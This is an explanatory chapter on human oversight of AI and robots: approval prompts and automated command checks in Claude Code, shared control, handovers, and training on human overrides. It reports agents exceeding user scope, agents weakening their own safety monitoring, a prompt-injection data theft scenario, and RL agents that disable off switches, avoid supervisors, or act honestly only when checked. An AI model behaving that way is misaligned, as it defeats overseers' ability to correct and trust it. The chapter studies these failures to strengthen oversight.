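Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence mostly contradicts. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a controversial algorithm on the grounds that a human will catch its mistakes, and blame that human when the algorithm fails. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

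Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm. The bail and radiology results support requiring this evidence, and the child-welfare results show that some agencies could provide it.

Accuracy is not the only reason to have a human make the decision. *Accountability* requires someone who must give reasons for a decision and answer for it. *Contestability* requires someone who can listen to the person affected, because that person may know a decisive fact that isn't in any file. *Legitimacy* is a third reason. How far youth should reduce a sentence is a judgement about what people deserve, and a society may want a judge to make it publicly under the law, even if a formula would predict reoffending better.

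These are good reasons to involve a person, but only if that person has authority, time and access to the evidence. Holding an employee responsible for the algorithm's errors when they have no power to change the result would be unfair and would shield the people who chose the algorithm.

The person who decides doesn't have to review every case. Suppose a benefits agency has 150 hours of staff time to handle 10,000 claims. It could have a person review each claim for 54 seconds, or let the AI decide and give 300 people who appeal a half-hour hearing each. If the law allows the automated decisions, the hearings would do more to make decisions contestable. But only people who realise that something went wrong and are able to pursue it will appeal, so the agency should also keep some of those hours to review a random sample of uncontested claims.

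## Approving, interrupting and steering an AI while it acts

A risk score or a suggested diagnosis has no effect until someone uses it. An AI agent uses tools to run programs, edit files or send messages, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. If its user notices a mistake ten minutes late, the agent may have built ten minutes of further work on it, so the user needs good timing as well as good judgement.

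Users of a software agent can approve each action before it happens, approve a plan and leave the agent to carry it out, or let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. A car or a robot arm needs new commands many times a second, so the person and the machine often steer together instead.

### Approving each action

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Such prompts give the user full control in principle, but a project can produce hundreds of them, nearly all for harmless commands. Many users start clicking "approve" without reading the command, a habit known as approval fatigue.

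Like other forms of overreliance, the habit of approving commands without reading them properly grows because checking rarely finds a problem. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes ten seconds, a careful user spends almost three hours reading for each dangerous command found.

Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the rule was often broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. An organisation that relies on approval prompts for oversight should find out how many of its staff still see them.

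Users who see prompts for individual actions approve 97 percent of them. An attentive user would approve just as many if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people read the prompts, testers have to include a command that users should reject.

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reads each command and decides whether to block it, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

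Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate stayed the same throughout. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through many prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue can explain only part of why testers missed so many dangerous commands, since they missed about five in six even at the beginning.

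### What the person adds to an automated check

Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the check had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

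If either the tester or the check can stop a command, 943 are stopped, and adding the tester raises the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The check missed 116 commands, and testers caught 6 of them. If the two made mistakes independently, testers would have caught 13.6 percent of the 116, or about 16. This suggests that the commands the check missed tended to look harmless to people.

If users could override the check, and approved blocked commands as readily as the testers approved theirs, only the 137 commands that the check blocked and the testers also rejected would stay blocked. The catch rate would fall to 13 percent. A warning from the check would probably make users more careful than the testers were, but an "allow anyway" button could still remove most of the protection, so designers should test it before adding it.

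In Claude Code's "auto mode", the check replaces approval prompts. When it blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. Read-only actions and edits to files within the project skipped the check. For other actions, a fast filter first gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. If the filter flagged a command, the model examined it again, reasoning step by step. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't influence the decision with a persuasive but wrong justification.

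Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of them, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. The check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

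Users know what they meant, so asking them about the scope of their request is more useful than asking them to inspect every command. The check can also make their reviewing more productive through deferral, in which it selects the commands they see. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and the check performs as it did in those tests. It would block about 48 commands, 8 of them dangerous. Someone who reviewed only the blocked commands would find that about one in six was dangerous, instead of one in a thousand, but about two dangerous commands would go unreviewed.

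### How far to trust the study

The study compares a company's product with the method the company was about to replace, and the company published the results itself. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. People may read more carefully when their own work or their employer's database is at risk.

The study also didn't count how many safe actions the check blocked. A check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command but been useless. The earlier figure of 0.4 percent makes this less of a worry, but it comes from a different version and different users. Human review needs the same count, because a tester who rejected commands at random would also have caught a few dangerous ones.

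Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

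The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that the check still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

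Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of the check could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second program before testing, and that program steals data. The user asked for the tests, and the command looks like a normal step in running them. He proposes giving agents no access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misled the agent. This protects the user even when the person and the check both miss the attack, but it rules out any task that needs that access.

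Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. The experiment tested clicking through routine prompts, not an engineer's review of one important change, so it doesn't contradict this advice. But it suggests keeping such reviews rare and separate from the routine prompts.

### Approving the plan

In ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of the single actions that Claude Code presents for approval, but 39 percent of the plans. A plan gives them more to judge. They may not know whether a long command is safe, but they usually know whether they want a new database or a small fix to the old one.

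Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each user message led to about ten actions by the agent on average. One decision about a plan can therefore replace many decisions about single actions, and the user makes it before the agent has done any work that would need undoing.

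The 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have changed their minds, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many they would notice. We also can't infer how well people review plans from the experiment with single commands.

An acceptable plan can also lead to an unacceptable action. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The user could have seen the problem in a plan that listed the branches and their location, but not in one that said only "delete old branches". Plan approval works better if the plan names its targets and marks the steps that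 can't be undone, and if an automated check covers each action as it happens.

### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for people who had used the agent about ten times.

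Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether users caught the agent's mistakes. Some of the additional interruptions may replace refusals at approval prompts. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

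Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. A high interruption rate can mean that users are alert, that the agent performs poorly, or that the instructions were poor.

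Interrupting also works only if the user notices a problem in time. If an agent acts every three seconds and its user looks at the screen once a minute, the agent can take up to 20 actions between looks. The user can reverse edits to files with a saved history, but stopping the agent won't undo an email it has already sent to 5,000 customers. The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. According to Bainbridge, even motivated people can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than half an hour.

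Designers can limit approval prompts to actions that nobody can reverse. In a sample of nearly a million actions from agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, which would mean about eight prompts per 1,000 actions. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions and could see only part of each customer's system. Developers would also need a reliable way to recognise irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

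The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for confirmation before acting. These questions involve users without requiring them to watch, but they can't replace outside checks because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not ask. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions too broadly and weakened the company's internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). People who monitor an agent need records and a stop button that the agent cannot change.

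### Blending human and machine commands

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller both influence a machine's movement at the same time. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system may both turn the steering wheel, or a user may move a robot arm with a joystick while software guides its hand towards a cup. The human usually knows the goal, and the machine can move more precisely.

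A common method is to take a weighted average of the two commands. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) gives the standard formula:

combined command = (1 − β) × human command + β × robot command

The weight β runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. The system usually raises β as its estimate of the person's goal becomes more certain. Dragan and Srinivasa formalised this approach as "policy blending", according to *SAPS* (2026).

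Averaging a good command from the user with a good command from the robot can produce a bad one. Suppose a bottle stands between a robot hand and a cup. The user steers left around the bottle, and the robot steers right at the same speed. With β at 0.5, the sideways commands cancel and the hand moves straight into the bottle. *Assistron* (2026) found that simple averaging could become ineffective in situations like this, when the robot's model had several possible movements that conflicted with the user's command. Its alternative uses the whole range of the robot's possible movements to find assistance that agrees with the user. If the robot could also go left around the bottle, it would help the user do that.

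### Inferring the person's goal

To help someone reach for an object, the robot has to work out which object they want. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) used the operator's joystick movements and gaze. Suppose there are six objects, each equally likely at first. The operator's joystick movement is nine times as likely if they want the tape as if they want any other object, and their gaze is five times as likely. If these clues are independent, the tape gets a weight of 9 × 5 = 45, and the other five objects get 1 each. The probability that the operator wants the tape is then 45/50, or 90 percent, and the probability for each other object is 2 percent.

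The system then turns these probabilities into a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H = −(sum over all objects of p × log p) / log(number of objects)

H is 1 when all the objects are equally likely and 0 when the system is certain. In this example it is about 0.27. When choosing the next movement, the system gives a weight of 0.27 to staying close to where the operator is steering and 0.73 to approaching the likely goals. If the operator looks at another object and changes direction, H rises and the operator regains influence. (The real system also smooths the probabilities so that a single glance doesn't change them too much.)

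Researchers working at Amazon had 20 people use a robot arm to remove items from a bin in a set order. They compared their method with two others that based the robot's assistance on its distance from the objects.

| | Gaze and joystick | Distance to one preset target | Distance to several targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Distance the hand travelled | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
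| "I felt I was in control" (out of 7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The method that used distance to several targets sometimes pulled the hand towards objects the operator didn't want, because the items lay close together. Participants often called it abrupt. On average, the robot had about two thirds of the control with the gaze-based method and about a quarter with the method in the middle column, yet people felt no less in control with the gaze-based method. They apparently cared more about whether the robot went where they wanted than about how much they steered.

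The experiment had no condition in which people moved the arm without assistance, so it shows that one form of help was better than two others but can't establish augmentation. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study that did compare performance with and without help. It tested a wearable brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands, with an AI that infers what the user is trying to do. With the AI's help, a paralysed participant controlled a computer cursor about four times as well and moved four blocks with a robot arm. The participant couldn't complete the arm task without the AI, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). This is a large augmentation, but the result comes from only one paralysed person.

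*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that users who don't know the robot has correctly guessed their goal keep steering when they could let go. If the guess is wrong, they may not notice until the robot has moved well off course. The paper proposes making the robot's movement show its guess. For example, if a box of tissues and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path to the tissues also looks like a path to the cup. A robot that has guessed the tissues therefore takes a slightly longer path that clearly leads to them.

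### When both correct the same error

A person and a machine can make each other's control worse even when they have the same goal. Suppose a car is 10 centimetres to the right of where it should be. At each step, a controller measures the error and moves the car 1.2 times that distance in the opposite direction. It first moves the car 12 centimetres to the left, which leaves it 2 centimetres too far left. It then moves the car 2.4 centimetres to the right, which leaves it 0.4 centimetres too far right. The error soon becomes negligible.

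Now suppose the driver and the lane-keeping system both behave this way, and the car adds their corrections together, for a total of 2.4 times the error. The first step moves the car 24 centimetres to the left, leaving it 14 centimetres off on the other side. The next two errors are 19.6 and −27.4 centimetres. The car gets further from its line at every step, even though either controller alone would bring it back.

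If the driver corrects a fraction d of the error and the machine corrects a fraction m, then

next error = (1 − d − m) × current error

The errors shrink only if d + m is between 0 and 2. If the machine's m is 1.2, the driver's d must stay below 0.8. But a driver who feels the car swing too far may steer harder, which raises the total. Testing the driver and the machine separately would not reveal this problem.

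One way to prevent the conflict is to divide a fixed amount of control between the human and the machine instead of adding two full commands. If each command gets a weight of one half, the total correction is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the errors are again 10, −2, 0.4. The machine can also reduce its control when its help isn't needed. In the simulations in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), a steering system yields to a driver whose input is strong enough to avoid an obstacle, and takes more control when the driver's input is too weak.

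But a system that adjusts its own share of control must judge the situation correctly, and its actions may distort what it measures. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, warn that a faulty assistant can change both the vehicle's path and the pilot's workload. If the system uses that workload to decide how much assistance to allow, the fault can also shift the limits on assistance. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where an automatic system acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly intervened against the pilots' wishes, with catastrophic results.

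Their solution is to run a model of how the aircraft would fly with the pilot alone, and limit how far the assistance can move the real aircraft from that path. Switching the assistance off always satisfies the limit. In the car example, the driver alone would produce errors of 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08. If the machine could move the car at most 1 centimetre from that path, the errors would be 10, −3, 1.4, −1.08. The machine would still make the driving slightly worse, but the errors would no longer grow.

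Uzun and Yildiz tested the method in a simulation of an F-16 fighter whose pilot tries to follow a changing pitch angle. The aircraft adds the pilot's commands to the machine's. The table shows how much the average tracking error changed compared with the pilot alone.

| Assistance | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Slowly drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% |
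| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The amplified assistance is a version of the two-controller problem. It corrects in the right direction but so strongly that the pilot and assistant together become unstable. With the limit in place, the pilot does better even with this assistant than alone. However, the limit also removes more than half the benefit of normal assistance. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the faults are and how much harm they would do.

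The simulated pilot was a fixed set of equations, so it could not panic, adapt or misunderstand the assistance as a human pilot might. The method also assumes that the pilot can fly the aircraft stably alone. Someone who needs a brain-computer interface to move an arm may have no adequate unassisted path for the system to stay close to, and turning off the assistance may not be a safe default.

### Handing control over and back

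Sometimes one party has to take over completely. This can make a robot move suddenly if the new party's command differs from the robot's current movement. Suppose a robot's hand is 10 centimetres above a table while the operator's hand controller is at a position that corresponds to 30. If the robot copied the controller's position, its hand would jump 20 centimetres. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, avoid this by matching the two positions at the moment of takeover. After that, the robot follows only the changes in the operator's hand position.

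The person also has to understand the situation before taking over. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres a second, so it travels 150 metres while a driver takes five seconds to look up and work out what is happening. An emergency is therefore a poor time to begin a handover, as Bainbridge's account of operators in sudden failures suggests. The car has to warn the driver early, or be able to slow down and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond.

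Jiang and colleagues give the operator a headset that shows the robot's planned path as a line of coloured points in the real room, so the operator can see a problem before it happens. If the path leads to a mistake, such as moving to the pot without first picking up the carrot, the operator holds a trigger and steers the arm. Meanwhile, the robot's software keeps calculating what it would do next, and the headset keeps displaying it. When the plan looks acceptable, the operator releases the trigger and the robot takes over again.

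This also makes it safer to return control, because an operator who has fixed one mistake might otherwise hand the arm back to software that is about to repeat it. But the researchers measured how well robots performed after training on these corrections, not how many mistakes the operators prevented during the takeovers. The preview also covers only the next 1.5 seconds. That may be enough for a robot arm moving a carrot, but for a car at 108 kilometres an hour it would cover only the next 45 metres.

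## Training on human overrides and corrections

When an operator takes over a robot arm that is about to make a mistake, the takeover also produces training data. A log can record what the robot was going to do, what the operator did instead and how the task ended, but usually not why the operator stepped in. Developers therefore have to decide how to interpret each override before they can train on it.

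*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on a self-driving car's brakes just before a collision. Developers could treat the braking as a demonstration, which would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment. They could treat it as a penalty for the actions before it, which would teach the car not to get into that position. They could also treat it as a hint about what to try, so that the car would try braking in such situations and keep doing it only if its trips went better.

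Sometimes an override gives no useful training signal. A driver may override the AI just to stop and pick up a friend. Claude Code's users sometimes interrupted it because they already had enough help. Penalising the agent for those interruptions would discourage work that had gone well.

### Copying the correction

A policy trained only on recorded demonstrations learns only from situations the expert got into. One mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how these mistakes can compound. If each step of a task is assigned a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because the policy has T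 chances to make a first mistake, and each can affect up to T steps. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to 10.

Their remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). Developers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. They then let the policy run, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the earlier data, and retrain. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. If the policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches on its own, and the expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. With u = 3, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.3.

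Labelling every situation is awkward when a car or robot is moving. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person take over when necessary and trains on what they do during the takeover. Both versions assume that the person's actions are worth copying. In the braking example, a car that copied the person would avoid the collision but still follow too closely.

### Penalising what came before

Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, learns from the timing of the override instead. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then passes the penalty back to earlier actions. If rewards lose 5 percent of their value with each step of delay, an action that unavoidably leads to the penalised step ten steps later gets a value of about −0.6 (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). An action that avoids the takeover gets 0, so the car can learn to slow down early even if no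 driver showed it how.

The researchers tested this on simulated tasks with simulated experts of varying skill. The table shows results for a robot hand turning a pen, where an excellent expert would score 100.

| Expert's own score | RLIF, overrides when the robot's action is worse | RLIF, overrides at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
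| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With well-timed overrides, the policy far outperformed the weakest expert. But the simulated experts decided when to step in by using a separate estimate of how well the robot was doing, which could be much better than their own control skills. Making that estimate less accurate made the policy worse. The method also worked with a real operator, reaching 100 percent success at fitting a peg into a hole after 20 minutes.

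Training a robot with a penalty for each override rewards any behavior that operators don't override, including doing nothing. A robot that sits still for an hour without a takeover gets the best possible score, so operators need to step in when it is idle as well as when it makes a mistake.

### Judging the correction by its result

If a system can detect whether the task succeeded, it doesn't have to assume that the human's action was right or that the robot's was wrong. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built on this principle. A classifier gives a reward when it detects from camera images that the task is complete. An operator watches the robot practise and, when it gets stuck or goes wrong, takes over with a 3D mouse.

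The system keeps two stores of data, one that begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and another that collects everything that happens during practice. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each round of training draws equally from the two stores, so the learner sees corrections often, but it doesn't have to copy them because the task reward determines how much each action is worth.

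HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in every test after training that took one to two and a half hours on most tasks. Policies trained by imitation, mostly using HG-DAgger with a similar number of corrections, succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds instead of 9.6, because training rewarded faster success more and they could drop the operator's slow movements. Corrections mattered much more on some tasks than on others. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot never assembled a car dashboard, but it flipped an object in a pan every time.

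Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and completing the task, because this can make the learner overestimate how good a situation is, especially early in training. Suppose a robot keeps jamming a peg against the edge of a hole, and the operator always takes over and finishes the job. In the data, success often follows a jammed peg, so the learner may assign jamming too high a value. Short corrections that leave the robot to complete the task give better evidence of what it can do alone.

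### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

These methods deliberately use overrides for training, but overrides can also affect training when designers meant them only as a safety measure. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out how. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the policy picks an action and the environment responds. Their modified-action model adds a rule that determines which action is carried out, based on the situation and the policy. The rule can represent a supervisor who replaces dangerous actions, a damaged motor, or an overseer who inspects the whole policy before letting it act.

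Several common algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward after action a is carried out in situation s. After each step they move this estimate part of the way towards

reward received + γ × Q(next situation, next action)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a supervisor replaces "accelerate" with "brake", the learner updates its estimate for braking, because that is what the car did. The algorithms differ in which next action they put into the formula:

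- **Q-learning** uses the action with the highest estimate, even if a supervisor would have blocked it.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the action the policy picks, before any override.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that was carried out, including any override.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation during training and, for Virtual Sarsa, that the policy settles on the actions with the highest estimated values. Empirical Sarsa's estimates include the effect of future overrides. It converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none.

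Direct reward maximisation works without such estimates. Evolution strategies, for example, try many slightly different policies and move towards those that earn the most reward. The result is the best policy *given* the overrides.

A learner can adapt to overrides in two ways. A learner with an "adversarial state incentive" favours situations where overrides restrict it less, so it might disable an off switch. One with an "adversarial policy incentive" favours policies that don't trigger an override at the current step, so it might try to look harmless to an overseer. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither incentive. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, and direct reward maximisation has both.

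### An example with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor with an attendant or a longer corridor without one. The unsupervised route is worth 6, and the supervised route is worth 8 if the robot goes straight through a door at the end. Half the time, the attendant overrides the robot and sends it on a detour, which reduces the route's value to 2. For simplicity, later rewards count in full.

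Q-learning and Empirical Sarsa both learn that going through the door is worth 8 and the detour 2, but they value the supervised corridor differently. Q-learning assumes the robot will take the best action at the door, so it values the corridor at 8 and keeps the supervised route over the unsupervised one, which is worth 6. Empirical Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken there, which gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, so it switches to the unsupervised route. The reward function has no term for the attendant, and the robot avoids supervision only because supervised trips have earned less reward.

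Q-learning preserves the supervision, but the robot doesn't learn what the attendant wants. It keeps trying to go through the door, expecting a reward of 8 per trip but getting 5. If the attendant was keeping it off a wet floor, the robot will drive across that floor on the first day without an attendant.

Adapting to overrides can therefore be good. Suppose going through the door slowly earns the robot 7, and the attendant never stops a robot that chooses to do this. Direct reward maximisation would find this policy, which would suit everyone. Empirical Sarsa wouldn't, because at the door it compares 8 for going fast with 7 for going slowly and doesn't account for the override that is about to happen. But if the robot could earn 7.5 by showing the attendant a slow speed and then going fast, direct reward maximisation would favour that instead.

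### What the algorithms did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested this kind of deception in a small artificial environment. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward, known as reward hacking, earns 1 more in either place. Before any real run, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent receives −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

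The results were the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Place chosen | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is stopped | 0.6 |
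| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes honestly | Completes honestly | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found the policy that behaves well when the supervisor checks, then exploits the flaw afterwards. The researchers argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

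They also used two existing test environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa made the mistake of drinking the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

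No algorithm handled both the whisky and the off switch correctly, because each one either accounted for changed actions in both cases or ignored them in both. Designers can solve this by choosing which action to record. If the log contains the action the drunk agent *chose*, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of how the environment responds and learns to avoid the whisky. Recording the chosen action would be a mistake for the off switch, because when a supervisor overrides that action, Q-learning can learn to avoid the supervisor.

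### Language-model agents

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover algorithms that store a separate number for every situation and action. Language models are far too large for that, and Langlois and Everitt didn't test any. Applying their results to AI agents that write code or send emails is therefore an inference.

Developers often train agents that run commands with reinforcement learning that scores whole attempts at a task, which is closer to direct reward maximisation than to Q-learning. Suppose an automated check blocks some of an agent's commands during training, and the agent is rewarded only for finishing the task. Attempts that avoid being blocked will tend to score higher, whether the agent uses a safer command or splits a dangerous one into parts that the check doesn't detect. If both approaches finish the task, they earn the same reward.

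An override has this effect only if it happens during training or if developers later train on the record. OpenAI's report describes agents that weakened its monitoring, which resembles the behaviour of the agents that disabled their off switch, but the resemblance doesn't show that training with overrides was the cause. A developer could test this by training two copies of an agent, one with blocked actions in its training and one without, and comparing how often each tries to get round a new check.

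### When people step in

How much an AI can learn from an override depends on why and how people intervene. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task and graded the actions using its estimates of how close each situation was to success.

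People tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, rather than after a single bad action. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. A rule based on recent progress predicted takeovers better than one based on bad actions, but neither predicted them well. In held-out data, the progress rule found 61 percent of takeovers, and 17.5 percent of its alarms were correct. The bad-action rule found 45 percent, and 11 percent of its alarms were correct. Stalled progress is therefore a common reason to intervene, but much of people's timing remains unexplained.

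Late takeovers are a problem for RLIF, which penalizes the last step before the takeover. If an operator waits through two seconds of fumbling, the step that gets the −1 may be no worse than the 20 before it. Reinforcement learning can spread the penalty to earlier steps, but the step it starts from is arbitrary.

The corrections were also far from perfect. After the average correction, the remaining time to finish was 3.16 times what it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for the human demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections, so for some people, copying every correction would have been only slightly better than choosing at random between the human's action and the robot's.

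The trained policies also often learned different actions from the ones people had used to correct them. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is because a task can have several good solutions. A person may keep steering the gripper to the left side of a cup while the robot is learning to grasp the right side. Either grasp works, but a policy that averages the two may close the gripper on the middle of the cup and fail.

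These estimates may be less accurate for situations that the grading policy rarely encountered itself, so the policy may have graded some good human solutions as poor. The participants were also few and already had experience with robots, and beginners' corrections might well be worse.

### Using corrections as hints

Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from these findings, encourages the robot to try the actions people took without requiring it to copy them. Each step taken by a human earns a small bonus on top of the task reward. A bonus like this could easily teach the robot that getting stuck is as good as succeeding. Suppose success is worth 1, the bonus is 0.1 a step, and a human typically takes ten steps to rescue the robot. An action that gets the robot stuck then leads to ten bonuses, worth about 1 in total.

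To prevent this, Q-OIL uses two critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of everything afterwards from the task critic:

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × task critic's value of what follows

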